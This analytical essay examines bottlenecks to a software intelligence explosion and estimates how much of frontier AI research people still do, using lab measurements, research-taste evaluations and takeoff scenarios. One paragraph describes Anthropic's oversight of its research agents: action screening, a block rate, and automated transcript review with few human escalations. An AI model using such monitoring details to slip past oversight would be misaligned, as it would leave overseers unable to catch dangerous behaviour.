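$E$ is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can run. $K_{\text{research}}$ is its computing power for research, $K_{\text{training}}$ is the amount it uses to train its main models, and $x$ adjusts for what it can learn from smaller experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is as informative as a full-size one, $x$ is 1,000.

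The price of such an experiment rose faster than wages because models grew faster than chips got cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their research money on computing, so they probably had no substitute for it. The elasticity of substitution estimated from the same spending records is now about zero.

Neither version is easy to trust. The staff numbers include people who don't do research. For research computing, Whitfill and Wu had only a press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, so they applied that ratio to every company in every year. This fixes the number of frontier experiments by assumption, and they warn that this could make the estimate badly wrong. The version with raw computing power has better data, but if it were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation shouldn't have changed the answer, and doing so changed it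 completely. That is some reason to think the size of experiments matters, though it gives little indication of how much.

If experiments and thinking can't replace each other, extra AI researchers soon stop adding anything. Whitfill and Wu find that a software intelligence explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as technology advances. But if ideas did get easier to find, an ordinary human staff could set off an explosion without any AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

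The best reply is that AI might raise $x$ by learning more from small experiments than people can. But a single improvement wouldn't be enough. If $x$ rose from 10 to 1,000 and stayed there, the company could run a hundred times as many useful experiments, but that number would still be fixed while the supply of AI researchers kept growing. For acceleration to continue, AI would have to keep learning from ever smaller experiments. Chan and colleagues mention other ways round the problem, such as cheaper experiments, approaches that use less computing power and improvements that need no experiments at all, but nobody knows how much these could help.

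Fixed hardware causes another problem, because some improvements only help larger models. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Tom Davidson, considers what would happen if software progress ran half as fast once training runs stopped growing. The returns to research effort, $r$, would halve, so even the highest central estimate for language models would fall from 1.89 to 0.95, just below the level at which progress can keep accelerating. Davidson argues for a fast intelligence explosion, but he accepts that this slowdown could very plausibly block one.

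If experiments limit the pace of AI progress, removing the remaining people frees no chips for more experiments. It could even slow progress if those people were better than AI at choosing which experiments to run.

### How many researchers can work at once

Even with plenty of chips, a vast number of researchers may struggle to work productively in parallel. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with ordinary production. A company can double its output by building a second identical factory, but a second team that writes the same blueprint adds nothing, since one copy is enough. More researchers therefore help only if somebody can split the work into different useful pieces that people or machines can do at the same time, and then combine the results.

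His example is a factory that makes robots. The factory won't become twice as productive in ten minutes, however many of today's engineers join the team. They have to find, install and test improvements, and some tests have to wait for earlier ones. A good simulator of the production line would let them test more at once, but somebody has to build it first.

Trammell calls tools that allow more research effort to be used at once "parallelization technology". Anthropic's software for running teams of agents is an example. In his model, effective research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the amount that current tools can put to use at once. The standard equations leave out the second quantity, so in them adding enough researchers can make progress arbitrarily fast.

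The outcome of full automation then depends on how quickly the tools improve. If they keep up with the growth of research effort, the standard result still holds. If they improve more slowly than effort but faster than the technology as a whole, an explosion happens but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough for ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. So an $r$ above 1 is still necessary for a software intelligence explosion but no longer guarantees one.

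Suppose that research effort doubles whenever AI efficiency doubles, but the usable part of it grows more slowly. As a rough estimate, the progress equation from earlier then implies that acceleration continues only if usable effort doubles at least $1/r$ times for each doubling of the total. If $r$ is 1.07, usable effort must double at least 0.93 times, which leaves almost no room for poor coordination. If $r$ is 1.89, it must double at least 0.53 times, so the tools could fall well behind without ending the acceleration.

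Part of this limit comes from people. New employees take months to learn a company's code, and a manager can follow only so many projects. AI researchers can all start with the same knowledge and read one another's logs immediately, so Trammell thinks that replacing people could greatly increase the number of researchers who can work together. But this would be a one-off gain, and copies of one model tend to overlook the same things. Trammell suspects that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects companies to learn to make their AI researchers more varied than a human team, though today they are much less varied.

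Almost no one has measured these limits. Trammell suggests giving increasingly large groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how much progress each group makes in a fixed time. The group size at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work would be a first estimate of how many agents can usefully work on one problem at once.

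### Waiting for the training run

Large training runs can take three months or more. Adding chips can shorten a run only up to a point, because each update to the model has to wait for the one before. Epoch AI studied 38 frontier language models and found that training times had grown by about 40% a year since 2020. It expects them to stop growing at around nine months, probably in 2027.

Companies may be able to get round that limit, because the tradeoff behind it favours shorter runs when progress is faster. A longer run uses more computing power, but it has to start earlier, with older methods and chips. If these improve at a rate $g$, a run of length $L$ that has to finish by a given date achieves an amount proportional to $Le^{-gL}$, which is largest when $L = 1/g$. Epoch AI assumes that each year algorithms improve threefold and chips get 35% better for the money. That makes $g$ about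 1.4 per year, so the best length is 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, the best length would fall to about one month.

Shortening training runs uses up some efficiency gains, which slows acceleration. Davidson tried to estimate by how much in a rough note, Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). When training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train a better model in the same time or an equally good one in half the time. Davidson's median guess was that software efficiency had to double five times for the pace of software progress to double. To keep training from falling behind, the company has to use one more doubling to halve the length of its runs. That makes six doublings instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

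This assumes that companies shorten their runs gradually as progress speeds up. If full automation arrives suddenly, while runs are still long, the delay is much greater. Davidson's spreadsheet starts with software progress already about ten times as fast as in early 2025 and gives the number of months until the model's curve reaches infinity:

| Doublings of software needed to double its pace | No retraining | First run lasts 30 days | First run lasts 100 days |
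|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 16 | 27 |
| 3 | 5 | 10 | 16 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 3.2 | 4.6 |

Retraining does not stop the acceleration in any of these cases, but it can make the acceleration take two or three times as long. Companies can also improve a model without retraining it from scratch, by training it further, giving it better tools or making it cheaper to run. Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much these methods can improve a model.

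The spreadsheet sets no minimum length for runs, but no real company could shorten its runs indefinitely. Ord calls the time for one cycle of the feedback loop the "generation time". It ranges from seconds for an agent that rewrites the software around it, to months for better ways of training, to decades for a new way of printing chips. The very short loops change only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of improvements quickly.

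Any lower limit on generation time would rule out a mathematical singularity, but progress could still be extremely fast. If each generation took a month and doubled AI efficiency, efficiency would grow 4,096-fold in a year. Tadepalli estimates that it has recently grown about 2.5-fold a year. Ord expects progress to speed up as machines take over the loop, then grow exponentially at a much higher rate, and finally level off. He also notes that AI research at ten times its human pace would bring a decade of progress every year, which would be dangerous even without further acceleration.

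### Human work hidden in the data

A laboratory with no human researchers might still rely on thousands of people to produce its training data. In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed (2026) argues that AI gets good at what it has practised, and that people still have to build much of the practice. He cites Mechanize, a company that makes simulated work environments for training AI. According to Reed, Mechanize says that one engineer spends about a week building each environment to fix one failure seen in a leading model.

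At that rate, if a model needed 5,000 such fixes (an invented figure), they would take one engineer about a hundred years, or 500 engineers ten weeks. If the engineers worked for a supplier, the laboratory could truthfully report that nobody on its staff did any research.

Reed argues that training AI to learn from fewer examples wouldn't necessarily help, because for most jobs the examples don't exist. The internet holds a lot of code but very few step-by-step records of people negotiating a deal or running a company. He doesn't think simulation can supply the missing examples, because AI can't easily tell whether it is getting better at a job it doesn't yet understand, and some answers depend on what customers want, which nobody knows until customers choose. Even in coding, software maintainers would have rejected almost half the solutions that automatic graders accepted on a well-known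 test.

In his essay, Reed allows that AI might automate AI research and still be poor at running a business. He goes further in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, saying that AI research itself involves skills people have never written down, such as judging which ideas are promising and managing huge clusters of chips. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds training environments for AI developers, told Transformer that the shortage of experts limits his work. For example, developers who want to train a model to resist attacks need people who are very good at attacking models, and there aren't many of them.

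The week it takes to build each environment may already be shrinking, though. The company employee at the Georgetown workshop who used AI tools to generate about a thousand environments can't have spent a week on each. We don't know whether these were as good as hand-made ones, and McIntyre warns that, at present, people who work too quickly produce "slop".

In Forethought's account, Davidson agrees that current methods need far too much data but expects automated researchers to invent better ones. Today's language models learn from roughly 100,000 to a million times as much text as a person ever processes, and people show that it is possible to learn from much less. The automated researchers could look for better training algorithms, improve how models learn from information they are given while in use, have AI produce training material from a few real examples, or search for an entirely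 new approach.

Reed might object that a method developed on computer tasks would fail in the real world. Davidson replies that a trained network is different from the method that trained it. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero learned both games by the same method, playing against itself. A laboratory also has more data on AI research than on any other job, because it can watch its own researchers and test whether their ideas work. This answers the objection well for AI research, but less well for jobs whose records belong to other companies.

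Davidson concedes two slowdowns. AI can learn today's techniques from millions of human explanations, but it won't have these for the new techniques it invents. And once it is better than the best people, it can't improve by copying them. He expects each problem to slow progress once without stopping it from accelerating. Two successive steps that would have taken four months and one month, for example, might instead take six months and a month and a half. He would be surprised if the slowdowns more than doubled the length of the whole explosion.

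That reasoning depends on the handicap staying about the same from one step to the next. In his example, the handicap would have to quadruple between the two steps to cancel the acceleration. But with $r$ at 1.07 and the duplication exponent at 0.5, each doubling of efficiency takes only about 2% less time than the one before, so a handicap that grew by slightly more than 2% with each doubling would stop progress from accelerating.

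Davidson expects AI to learn as efficiently as people only late in the explosion, and he thinks a lack of data could significantly delay the automation of AI research. One reader of his essay asked whether the explosion could start without human-level learning, since good judgement about a fast-moving field requires learning from only a few examples. People are still much better at this than AI. If the reader is right, a laboratory that removed its people as soon as AI could match their total output would lose them just when new techniques made them most useful.

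### Two projects with the same chips

Two hypothetical projects have the same chips and the same AI, but one is fully autonomous, while people do 5% of the tasks in the other. Before AI, one round of research took each project 100 days, with 60 days spent thinking and coding and 40 spent waiting for experiments to run. AI now thinks and codes a thousand times as fast. In the mixed project, people still do 5 of the 60 days' work at their old speed.

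The autonomous project needs only about an hour and a half for thinking and coding. How much faster it is overall depends on the experiments:

| Experiment time per round | Autonomous project | Project with 5% human tasks | Gain from removing people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 days | 40.1 days | 45.1 days | 1.1 times |
| 5 days | 5.1 days | 10.1 days | 2 times |
| 1 day | 1.1 days | 6.1 days | 5.7 times |
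| 1 hour | 2.4 hours | 5.1 days | 50 times |

The gain is roughly 1 plus the ratio of human time to the time that would remain without it. A forecaster therefore can't conclude much from the 5% alone. In the top row, making AI think a thousand times faster speeds up the autonomous project only 2.5 times, and removing the people from the mixed project adds very little. In the bottom row, the people account for nearly all of the delay.

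Other limits reduce the gain in the same way. Suppose experiments take a day, and each new generation of AI requires ten rounds of research followed by a 90-day training run. The autonomous project then takes 101 days per generation and the mixed one 151, so removing the people makes it 1.5 times as fast instead of 5.7 times. If instead every round needed a week of human work on training tasks, the autonomous project would take 8.1 days per round and the mixed one 13.1. Removing the researchers would make it 1.6 times as fast, because each round would still have to wait for the supplier's staff to do that work.

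With one-day experiments, the mixed project's chips are busy for only about one day in six. The project could keep them busy by running six lines of research in rotation, if it had enough people to make the decisions for all of them. It would then complete about as many experiments as the autonomous project, but each line would still have a new result to build on only once every six days.

So far we have assumed that AI makes decisions as well as people do. When experiments take 40 days, people need to be only slightly better to justify the wait for their decisions. If 40% of the experiments chosen by AI led to an improvement, people would break even at 45%. But if experiments took an hour, people would have to be fifty times as good, which is impossible when AI already succeeds 40% of the time.

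Both projects might start near the top of the table and move down it as better software made experiments faster and cheaper. The same five days of human work would go from 11% of each round to 98%. A company's people could therefore barely slow it down early in a takeoff but cause most of the delay later, even if they worked at the same pace throughout. If experiments stayed slow and expensive, the company might never reach that point.

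## Measuring how much of the work people still do

The 5% in that comparison is made up, because no AI company publishes the share of its research that still needs people. To calculate that share, a forecaster would divide the time people now spend on a piece of research by the time the same piece took before AI. Companies publish several figures that resemble this ratio, but taken at face value, Anthropic's alone would put the human share anywhere from 8% to 74%.

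### Code and staff estimates

By Anthropic's count, Claude was writing more than 80% of the company's new code by May 2026, up from a few per cent before the company released its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. If anything the count is low, because it misses some of Claude's lines and counts automatically generated files as written by people. But it covers only who typed the code and leaves out the rest of the job.

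The typical Anthropic engineer also added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, has tried to work out what the eightfold figure implies, though some of his colleagues disagree with his assumptions. If researchers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and every result needs fixed amounts of both kinds of work, then instant coding could at most double the number of results, and therefore the amount of code. With the amounts still fixed, code could rise eightfold only if work other than coding had taken up an eighth of their time or less.

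That's hard to believe of a research laboratory, so much of the new code probably goes into things people would once have skipped or settled some other way. A team might build and test five ideas instead of arguing about which one is best. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to one class of software errors, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Nobody would have spent four years on it, so those years shouldn't count as human work saved.

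Anthropic avoided this problem in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff. It asked how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview compared with no AI, on the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about four times as much. If AI's own working time is negligible, each piece of work took people a quarter of the time it would have taken without AI, so the human share was 25%. By October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, staff using the company's best internal model put their productivity at around 12 times what it would be without AI. That would bring the human share down to 8%.

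These are people's guesses about conditions they no longer work under. Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower than fourfold, partly because developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its framing and the granularity of its questions, and concluded that it provided little evidence about risk. "Productivity" is also vague. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers reading it as roughly the speed at which each person works. A researcher running six projects at once might instead mean the number finished in a month, even if each takes nearly as long as before.

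The extra code has also made human review more of a bottleneck. An engineer who spent an hour a day reviewing code in 2024 would need eight hours to read eight times as much with the same care. An automated reviewer now reads every proposed change first. When Anthropic tried it on old code, it caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website. People had let all of those bugs through, so the test is good evidence that AI review can catch bugs people miss, but very little evidence about whether it would catch the bugs people find.

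### Rating the work task by task

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September 2026, covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well people oversee the AI agents, and where the computing power goes. For the first measure, Anthropic borrowed a 0-to-5 scale from Epoch AI, which had listed more than sixty AI research tasks and rated how far current AI automates each one.

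Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the levels of AI involvement, starting with none at level 0. At level 3 AI "collaborates" and can do large portions of a task under close human direction. At level 4 it "leads" and can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Level 5 is full autonomy, where AI finds a problem, decides what needs doing, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use. In August Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

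The remaining 74% isn't the human share, because Claude also does a lot of the work that it doesn't lead, and people still supervise the rest. To get a human share out of the index, somebody has to guess how much of the old human time is left at each level. The table tries two sets of guesses, both invented:

| Level of automation | Share of the work | Human time left, low guess | Human time left, high guess |
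|---|---|---|---|
| Claude leads | 26% | 5% | 25% |
| Claude collaborates | about 64% | 30% | 75% |
| Lower levels | about 10% | 80% | 100% |
| All work | 100% | 29% | 65% |

By Amdahl's law, a human share of 29% would let research run at most 3.5 times as fast, and a share of 65% would limit it to about 1.6 times. About four-fifths of the gap between the two shares comes from the middle row. So the published 26% matters less than how long people spend on work they do together with Claude, which nobody has published.

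The index has risen 26-fold in five months. Claude led only 1% of the work in March, according to The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic's work on next-generation AI*. But a task counts as led once AI can do most of it, so a small improvement could move many tasks past that threshold at about the same time. If the extra 25% of the work moved up from "collaborates" to "leads", the guesses above imply that the human share fell by between 6 and 13 percentage points over those five months, which is still fast but a much smaller change than the rise in the index.

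Also in March, the median researcher reported a fourfold gain. If Claude led 1% of the work then and collaborated on all the rest, that gain would mean people needed only a quarter of their old time on tasks where they were still directing it closely. I would expect that of some tasks but not of the average one. Either the staff overestimated, as Anthropic already suspects, or the index is slow to register help that saves people a lot of time.

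Anthropic built the index from Slack messages and other internal documents, so work that leaves a written record is easier to find than a conversation in which two senior researchers agree to drop a project. If the unwritten work is mostly judgement, the index will make research look more automated than it is.

The oversight figures show that people check very little of what agents do. In August, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform at any one time. Software screened every action before it happened and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system reviewed the agents' work afterwards. Each week it flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts for more automated review and passed about 50 to people. These checks look for dangerous behaviour, not whether an experiment worked, so they should be counted separately from the time researchers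 spend reading results.

Outsiders can verify only some of this. METR spent eleven weeks investigating how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. According to The Indian Express, it found that the gains came largely from people using AI as an assistant, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. That fits an index with most of the work at level 3 and none at level 5. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

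### Counting agents' hours

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how long AI agents work. By mid-August, agents in the company's research organisation were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total was lower than the people's.

Dividing one by 4.1 gives a human share of 24%, but an hour of agent time isn't equivalent to an hour of human time. An agent that watches a training run all day, which is one of the uses that have grown most, adds a whole workday to the total, though a person would have checked the run only occasionally. An agent that debugs in ten minutes what would take a person a day adds only ten minutes. The average also combines very different levels of use. The median researcher used a bit over $600 worth of AI a day, while the heaviest tenth of users each used more than $7,000 worth.

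OpenAI also sorted its agents' output using Epoch AI's list, which divides research into deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. High-level planning made up a tiny fraction of the text. This is consistent with the company's statement that people still set priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. But the fraction would be tiny even if agents did all the planning, because a decision to abandon a project takes a few hundred words, while writing its code and watching its experiments can take millions.

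The company's most useful figure here is how often people step in. Over six months, they did so at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The figure doesn't show how long each intervention took or whether it was necessary. A one-line correction counts the same as an hour of rewriting, and some people probably interrupt agents that were about to fix the mistake themselves.

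These totals omit some of the human work that has disappeared. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had broken. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding them. Posts to one of the main internal help channels also fell, apparently because researchers now ask an agent first.

### Testing judgement where there is a score

Both companies' figures leave people with the choosing and judging, so it matters whether AI could do these tasks if somebody let it.

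Anthropic identified 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed Claude the work up to that point and asked what to do next. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, compared Claude's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5 made the better suggestion 51% of the time and Mythos Preview 64%. The sample favors the models because it contains only moments when people chose badly. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's choice had been strong, the models' suggestions were better only about 20% of the time. If those two rates held in general, Mythos Preview would make the better suggestion more than half the time only if about two-thirds of a researcher's decisions were poor.

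Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) run a more controlled test in *TasteVal*. They define research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and they test the last two. Each of their eight tasks sets a fixed problem in AI research, such as curating training data, and allows 40 hours of computing on one H100, a chip widely used for AI. The model under test describes an experiment, a separate coding agent writes and runs the code and reports the score, and the model decides what to try next. The coding agent is Claude Opus 4.8 in every run, so differences in the tested models' programming skill don't affect the comparison.

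Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, who worked with the same coding agent under the same limits. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human standard, so the standard was the best of a few people rather than the best of all 24. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as this standard (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it typically needed less than half the computing time to reach the same score. It cost an average of $282 a run, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

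The models' efficiency on these tasks has doubled about every three months since December 2025, after doubling every 14 months before that. Their final scores still double about every 14.6 months. Newer models therefore reach a good result much sooner, but their final results are improving much more slowly than their efficiency.

An AI labeller with web access examined 540 of the models' chosen submissions and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% followed a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed one of the parts. People may just not come up with new ideas when they have forty hours and one chip, so this part of the test can't show that they are better than models at invention.

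### Testing judgement where there isn't one

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents something closer to a whole project. They found two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8 each paper's central question, six days, $3,000 of model use, credits for chips and access to the web. The agent had to write a paper good enough for a top conference, which the human authors then graded as reviewers would. Kirgis and colleagues call this a shadow evaluation because the agent works on the same question as the authors without seeing their work.

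The agents did all the engineering without help, and both papers failed. One got 2 out of 6 overall and the other got 1. Both agents proposed directions much like the authors' own, and the first paper got 3 out of 4 for originality, but the agents tested their ideas poorly. They dismissed promising hypotheses after trying them on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets, then presented the weak negative results as findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. They asked other AI systems to review drafts dozens of times, never got an acceptance, and mostly responded by adding caveats. They finished with more than half of the model budget unspent.

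The two designs differ in almost every way that affects how much judgement the agent needs:

| | TasteVal | Shadow evaluations |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | improve a score | answer a question in a publishable paper |
| Feedback | a reliable score, usually within ten minutes | reviews of drafts by other AI systems |
| Resources | 40 hours on one chip | six days, $3,000 of model use and chip credits |
| Human comparison | experts with the same time and chips | authors who had spent months on the question |
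| Judge | a scoring program | those authors, who knew that an AI wrote the paper |
| Sample | 8 tasks | 2 papers |

The difference between the two results can't be mainly due to Opus 5.5 being newer than Opus 4.8. Jaffe and Sherburn also tested Opus 4.8, which scored 0.84 times the human standard, with an interval of 0.45 to 1.78. The same model was roughly as good as an expert at choosing experiments for a known score but nowhere near good enough to produce a paper.

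The score seems to account for most of the difference between TasteVal and the shadow evaluations. In TasteVal, an agent with a bad idea finds out within the hour because its score doesn't go up. In a shadow evaluation, the agent has to decide for itself what would count as progress and notice when it isn't making any. Jaffe and Sherburn tried something in between by hiding the scoring method on four of their tasks. Claude Opus 5.0 dropped from 1.12 times the human standard to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5 also lost about half its efficiency. With so few tasks, the drops could be due to chance, and the comparison is unfair to the models because the experts had the score. Still, the drops are in the direction one would expect if the score matters.

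Both studies also found the same weakness in weighing evidence. The best experts in TasteVal first measured how much a result varied between runs, and later ignored any gain smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different random seed. Skipping these repeats does little harm when a clean score corrects most mistakes, but it does much more when a paper's conclusion depends on one comparison.

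Time may also explain some of the gap. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026), a review of such tests, notes that agents built on models from 2024 and 2025 beat human experts on AI research tasks when the time limit was short but lost when it was long. The researchers who wrote the two NeurIPS papers had months to discover that an approach was hopeless.

I don't put much weight on two papers, especially when the graders knew what they were grading and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got nearly all the same failures, so the failures weren't specific to one model. They haven't yet reported results for newer models. Still, it makes sense that AI can take over a lot of research judgement once somebody has turned the question into a number. A forecast should count that preparation as part of the human share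 of the work.

A small human share can also matter a lot. Jaffe and Sherburn put their trend into the economists' condition for self-sustaining progress, which multiplies three responses together. If AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people, the condition holds over most of the plausible range. If a third of the money goes to human researchers, it holds only in the upper half of the range, and it fails everywhere once experiments take more than about 30% of spending. They call this a naive extrapolation, and it assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate on one chip as in a real laboratory.

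### What people supplied

Anthropic published an experiment in April 2026 that shows the division of labour well. The problem was whether a weaker AI model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which people may eventually need to do with systems more capable than themselves. The measure was the fraction of a gap that a method recovers:

$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{result} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

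The gap is the difference between how well the weak supervisor does alone and how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. Two human researchers recovered about 23% of it in roughly a week. A group of Claude agents recovered 97%, using a total of 800 hours of agent time and about $18,000 of computing. The agents came up with the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared findings with one another.

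People chose the problem and created the scoring method. Most of the judgement went into those two steps, before the agents started, because they produced a single score with a known best value, which the shadow evaluations lacked. The agents also had about ten times as many hours as the two researchers they were compared with, if the researchers worked ordinary weeks. The winning method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, and someone had to discover that and presumably has to decide what to do about it.

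TasteVal gives a rough idea of how long it takes to turn a question into a score. Its tasks took an average of 30 hours each to design and build. The experts' cost per run, at $119 an hour, implies about 75 hours of paid time. If a project takes 30 hours to set up and 75 to solve, and AI takes over only the solving, the human share is 29% and the project can go at most 3.5 times as fast. If three projects can use the same scoring method, the human share falls to 12% and the limit rises to 8.5 times. A laboratory might need less setup time, since it needn't keep its tasks secret or make them fair to outsiders, or more, because its important questions are harder to score than a benchmark's.

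Agents can also choose their own problems. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that picked a question, did the research and revised its own paper, all without research input from people. It did this five times. AI reviewers rated the papers favourable or borderline for a workshop but not good enough for a main conference, and gave them low marks for novelty and generality. Nobody has checked those reviewers against human decisions, so their ratings are weak evidence. Judging ideas before anyone tries them is also unreliable. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* covers an older test in which a language model's ideas seemed more novel than researchers' ideas, but the advantage disappeared when experts carried out both.

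### Making an estimate

Someone with access to a company's records could get a reasonable figure for the human share like this:

1. List the tasks in the company's research and give each one the share of working time it took before AI. Epoch AI's list is a good start, but it needs the managers' decisions and any work that suppliers do on training data.
2. For each task, measure how many human hours now go into a finished piece of work that the company accepts. Include prompting, checking and repairs, and ignore lines of code and tokens.
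3. Add tasks that exist only because of AI, such as new checks on agents.
4. Record waiting time separately from working time.
5. Mark which human steps AI can't do and which ones the company has chosen to keep.

With invented numbers, steps 1 to 3 might give the following:

| Kind of work | Share of time before AI | Human time left on it | Contribution to the human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding | 10% | 90% | 9% |
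| Designing | 15% | 60% | 9% |
| Building | 40% | 15% | 6% |
| Running | 15% | 20% | 3% |
| Analysing | 15% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Communicating | 5% | 50% | 2.5% |
| New checks on agents | none | | 3% |
| Total | 100% | | 40% |

AI does 85% of the building in this laboratory, so its code figures would look much like Anthropic's. People still do 40% of the work, which limits research to 2.5 times the old speed. If AI took over the remaining 15% of the building, the human share would fall only to 34%. Halving the time people spend on designing and analysing would lower it to 32%.

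The human time left on each kind of work is the hardest part to measure, because people misjudge how much time they spend and may intervene more than they need to. A company could test whether the interventions are needed by picking one agent task in ten at random and forbidding anyone to step in until the agent finished. Experts who didn't know which tasks those were could then grade all the results. If the results without intervention were nearly as good, people had been spending time on interventions that added little, and the human share of the work could fall without any improvement in AI.

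The company's accounts would provide a cruder check, because the share of research spending that goes on computing instead of salaries should rise as AI replaces people. That share also rises when the company buys more chips for a bigger training run, so it isn't conclusive by itself. But a laboratory that reported a human share of 5% while its research payroll kept growing would need to explain the discrepancy.

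## Comparing takeoff scenarios with the pace of progress so far

A human share of 40% limits how fast research can run, but a forecaster can't infer from it how fast AI is improving. The companies have now published some records of that pace, which can be compared with the best-known takeoff scenarios. The scenarios differ mainly in how much people still do once progress starts to speed up.

### What people do in the scenarios

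In a 2023 essay for Planned Obsolescence, written when GPT-4 was new, Cotra criticised a popular picture of the intelligence explosion in which people do all the AI research until a superintelligence takes over all of it. She found this too all-or-nothing, because researchers she knew were already handing simple coding jobs to chatbots. One of them put off coding for six hours while ChatGPT was down. She expected each generation of models to take over harder tasks and make the next generation easier to build, so by the time AI could do all the research, it might already have sped up the field enormously. She didn't estimate how much of the acceleration would come before that point.

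Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that automating AI research would be enough to set off an intelligence explosion, even if much of the economy weren't automated. Vast numbers of AI systems doing this research could compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. People would do very little of the research, but they could still do most of the world's work, such as treating patients and building houses.

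*AI 2027*, the 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has a stage in between. Once AI can do all the coding, algorithms improve about 5 times as fast. Once it matches the best researchers at everything, they improve about 25 times as fast, which is far below the 417-fold figure that Davidson and Houlden took from the same project. Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that people without AI help would need about five years to get from the AI that does all the coding to the one that matches the best researchers. At five times the pace, that work would take one year, or less if the pace keeps rising. So people still choose the experiments and judge the results when progress first becomes five times as fast, and AI has taken over that work by the time it reaches 25 times.

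Getting a factor of five from coding alone would take 25 times the research effort, with the duplication exponent at 0.5. If nothing could replace the remaining human work, coding would need to have been 96% of the work. With the substitution elasticity at 0.61 and unlimited AI labour, about 72% would be enough. Ryan Greenblatt, the AI safety researcher who helped write the comparison of imaginary companies, thinks *AI 2027* is too optimistic here and expects a factor of about three. With the same elasticity and unlimited AI labour, coding would need to have been about 58% of the work. All of these thresholds would be lower if AI mainly sped up each project instead of letting the company run more of them at once.

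### Whether messy research resists automation

In *State of play of AI progress* (Interconnects, 2025), AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that AI research is much messier than the *AI 2027* scenario allows. Researchers look through the data, build intuitions and sometimes start an expensive training run on a feeling they can't fully explain. AI is good at quick trial and error against a narrow signal such as a test score. That makes a model somewhat better, but Lambert doesn't think it would have led anyone to train the first GPT-3.

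One of Lambert's examples comes from Tülu 3, an open language model. Its developers added a small set of synthetic data for following instructions, and the model also got better at mathematics and reasoning. Lambert calls this a lucky find because nobody could have reached it by making steady improvements to a score. He also doubts that companies short of chips would give automated researchers free use of billions of dollars' worth of them. He expected people and AI to do research together for the next few years, with a lot of progress but no obvious acceleration.

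Greenblatt replied in the comments that *AI 2027* already accepts much of this. It gets from 5 to 25 through AI that is better than people at the whole job, including the messy parts, rather than by writing code faster. The disagreement is therefore about how long such AI would take to build. Greenblatt points out that the field went from AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, to GPT-4 in about ten years, though growing computing power drove much of that. The step from an excellent AI coder to an excellent AI researcher seems smaller to him, so he estimates that it would take people without AI help 3 to 10 years, not 30.

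He also suggests ways to train judgement. Developers could reward a model when its idea improves results in a small experiment, or have it predict how training runs will turn out. On chips, he notes that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance was falling 9- to 40-fold a year. Automated researchers that sped this up would soon save more computing power than they used.

Lambert answered that he rejected the fivefold starting point and that the rest followed from it. He didn't think the gains AI was making would necessarily turn into scientific intuition. This is probably the main disagreement, because Greenblatt's training methods only work if judgement learned on questions with clear answers carries over to questions without them. The failed NeurIPS papers suggest that this judgement carried over poorly as of Claude Opus 4.8.

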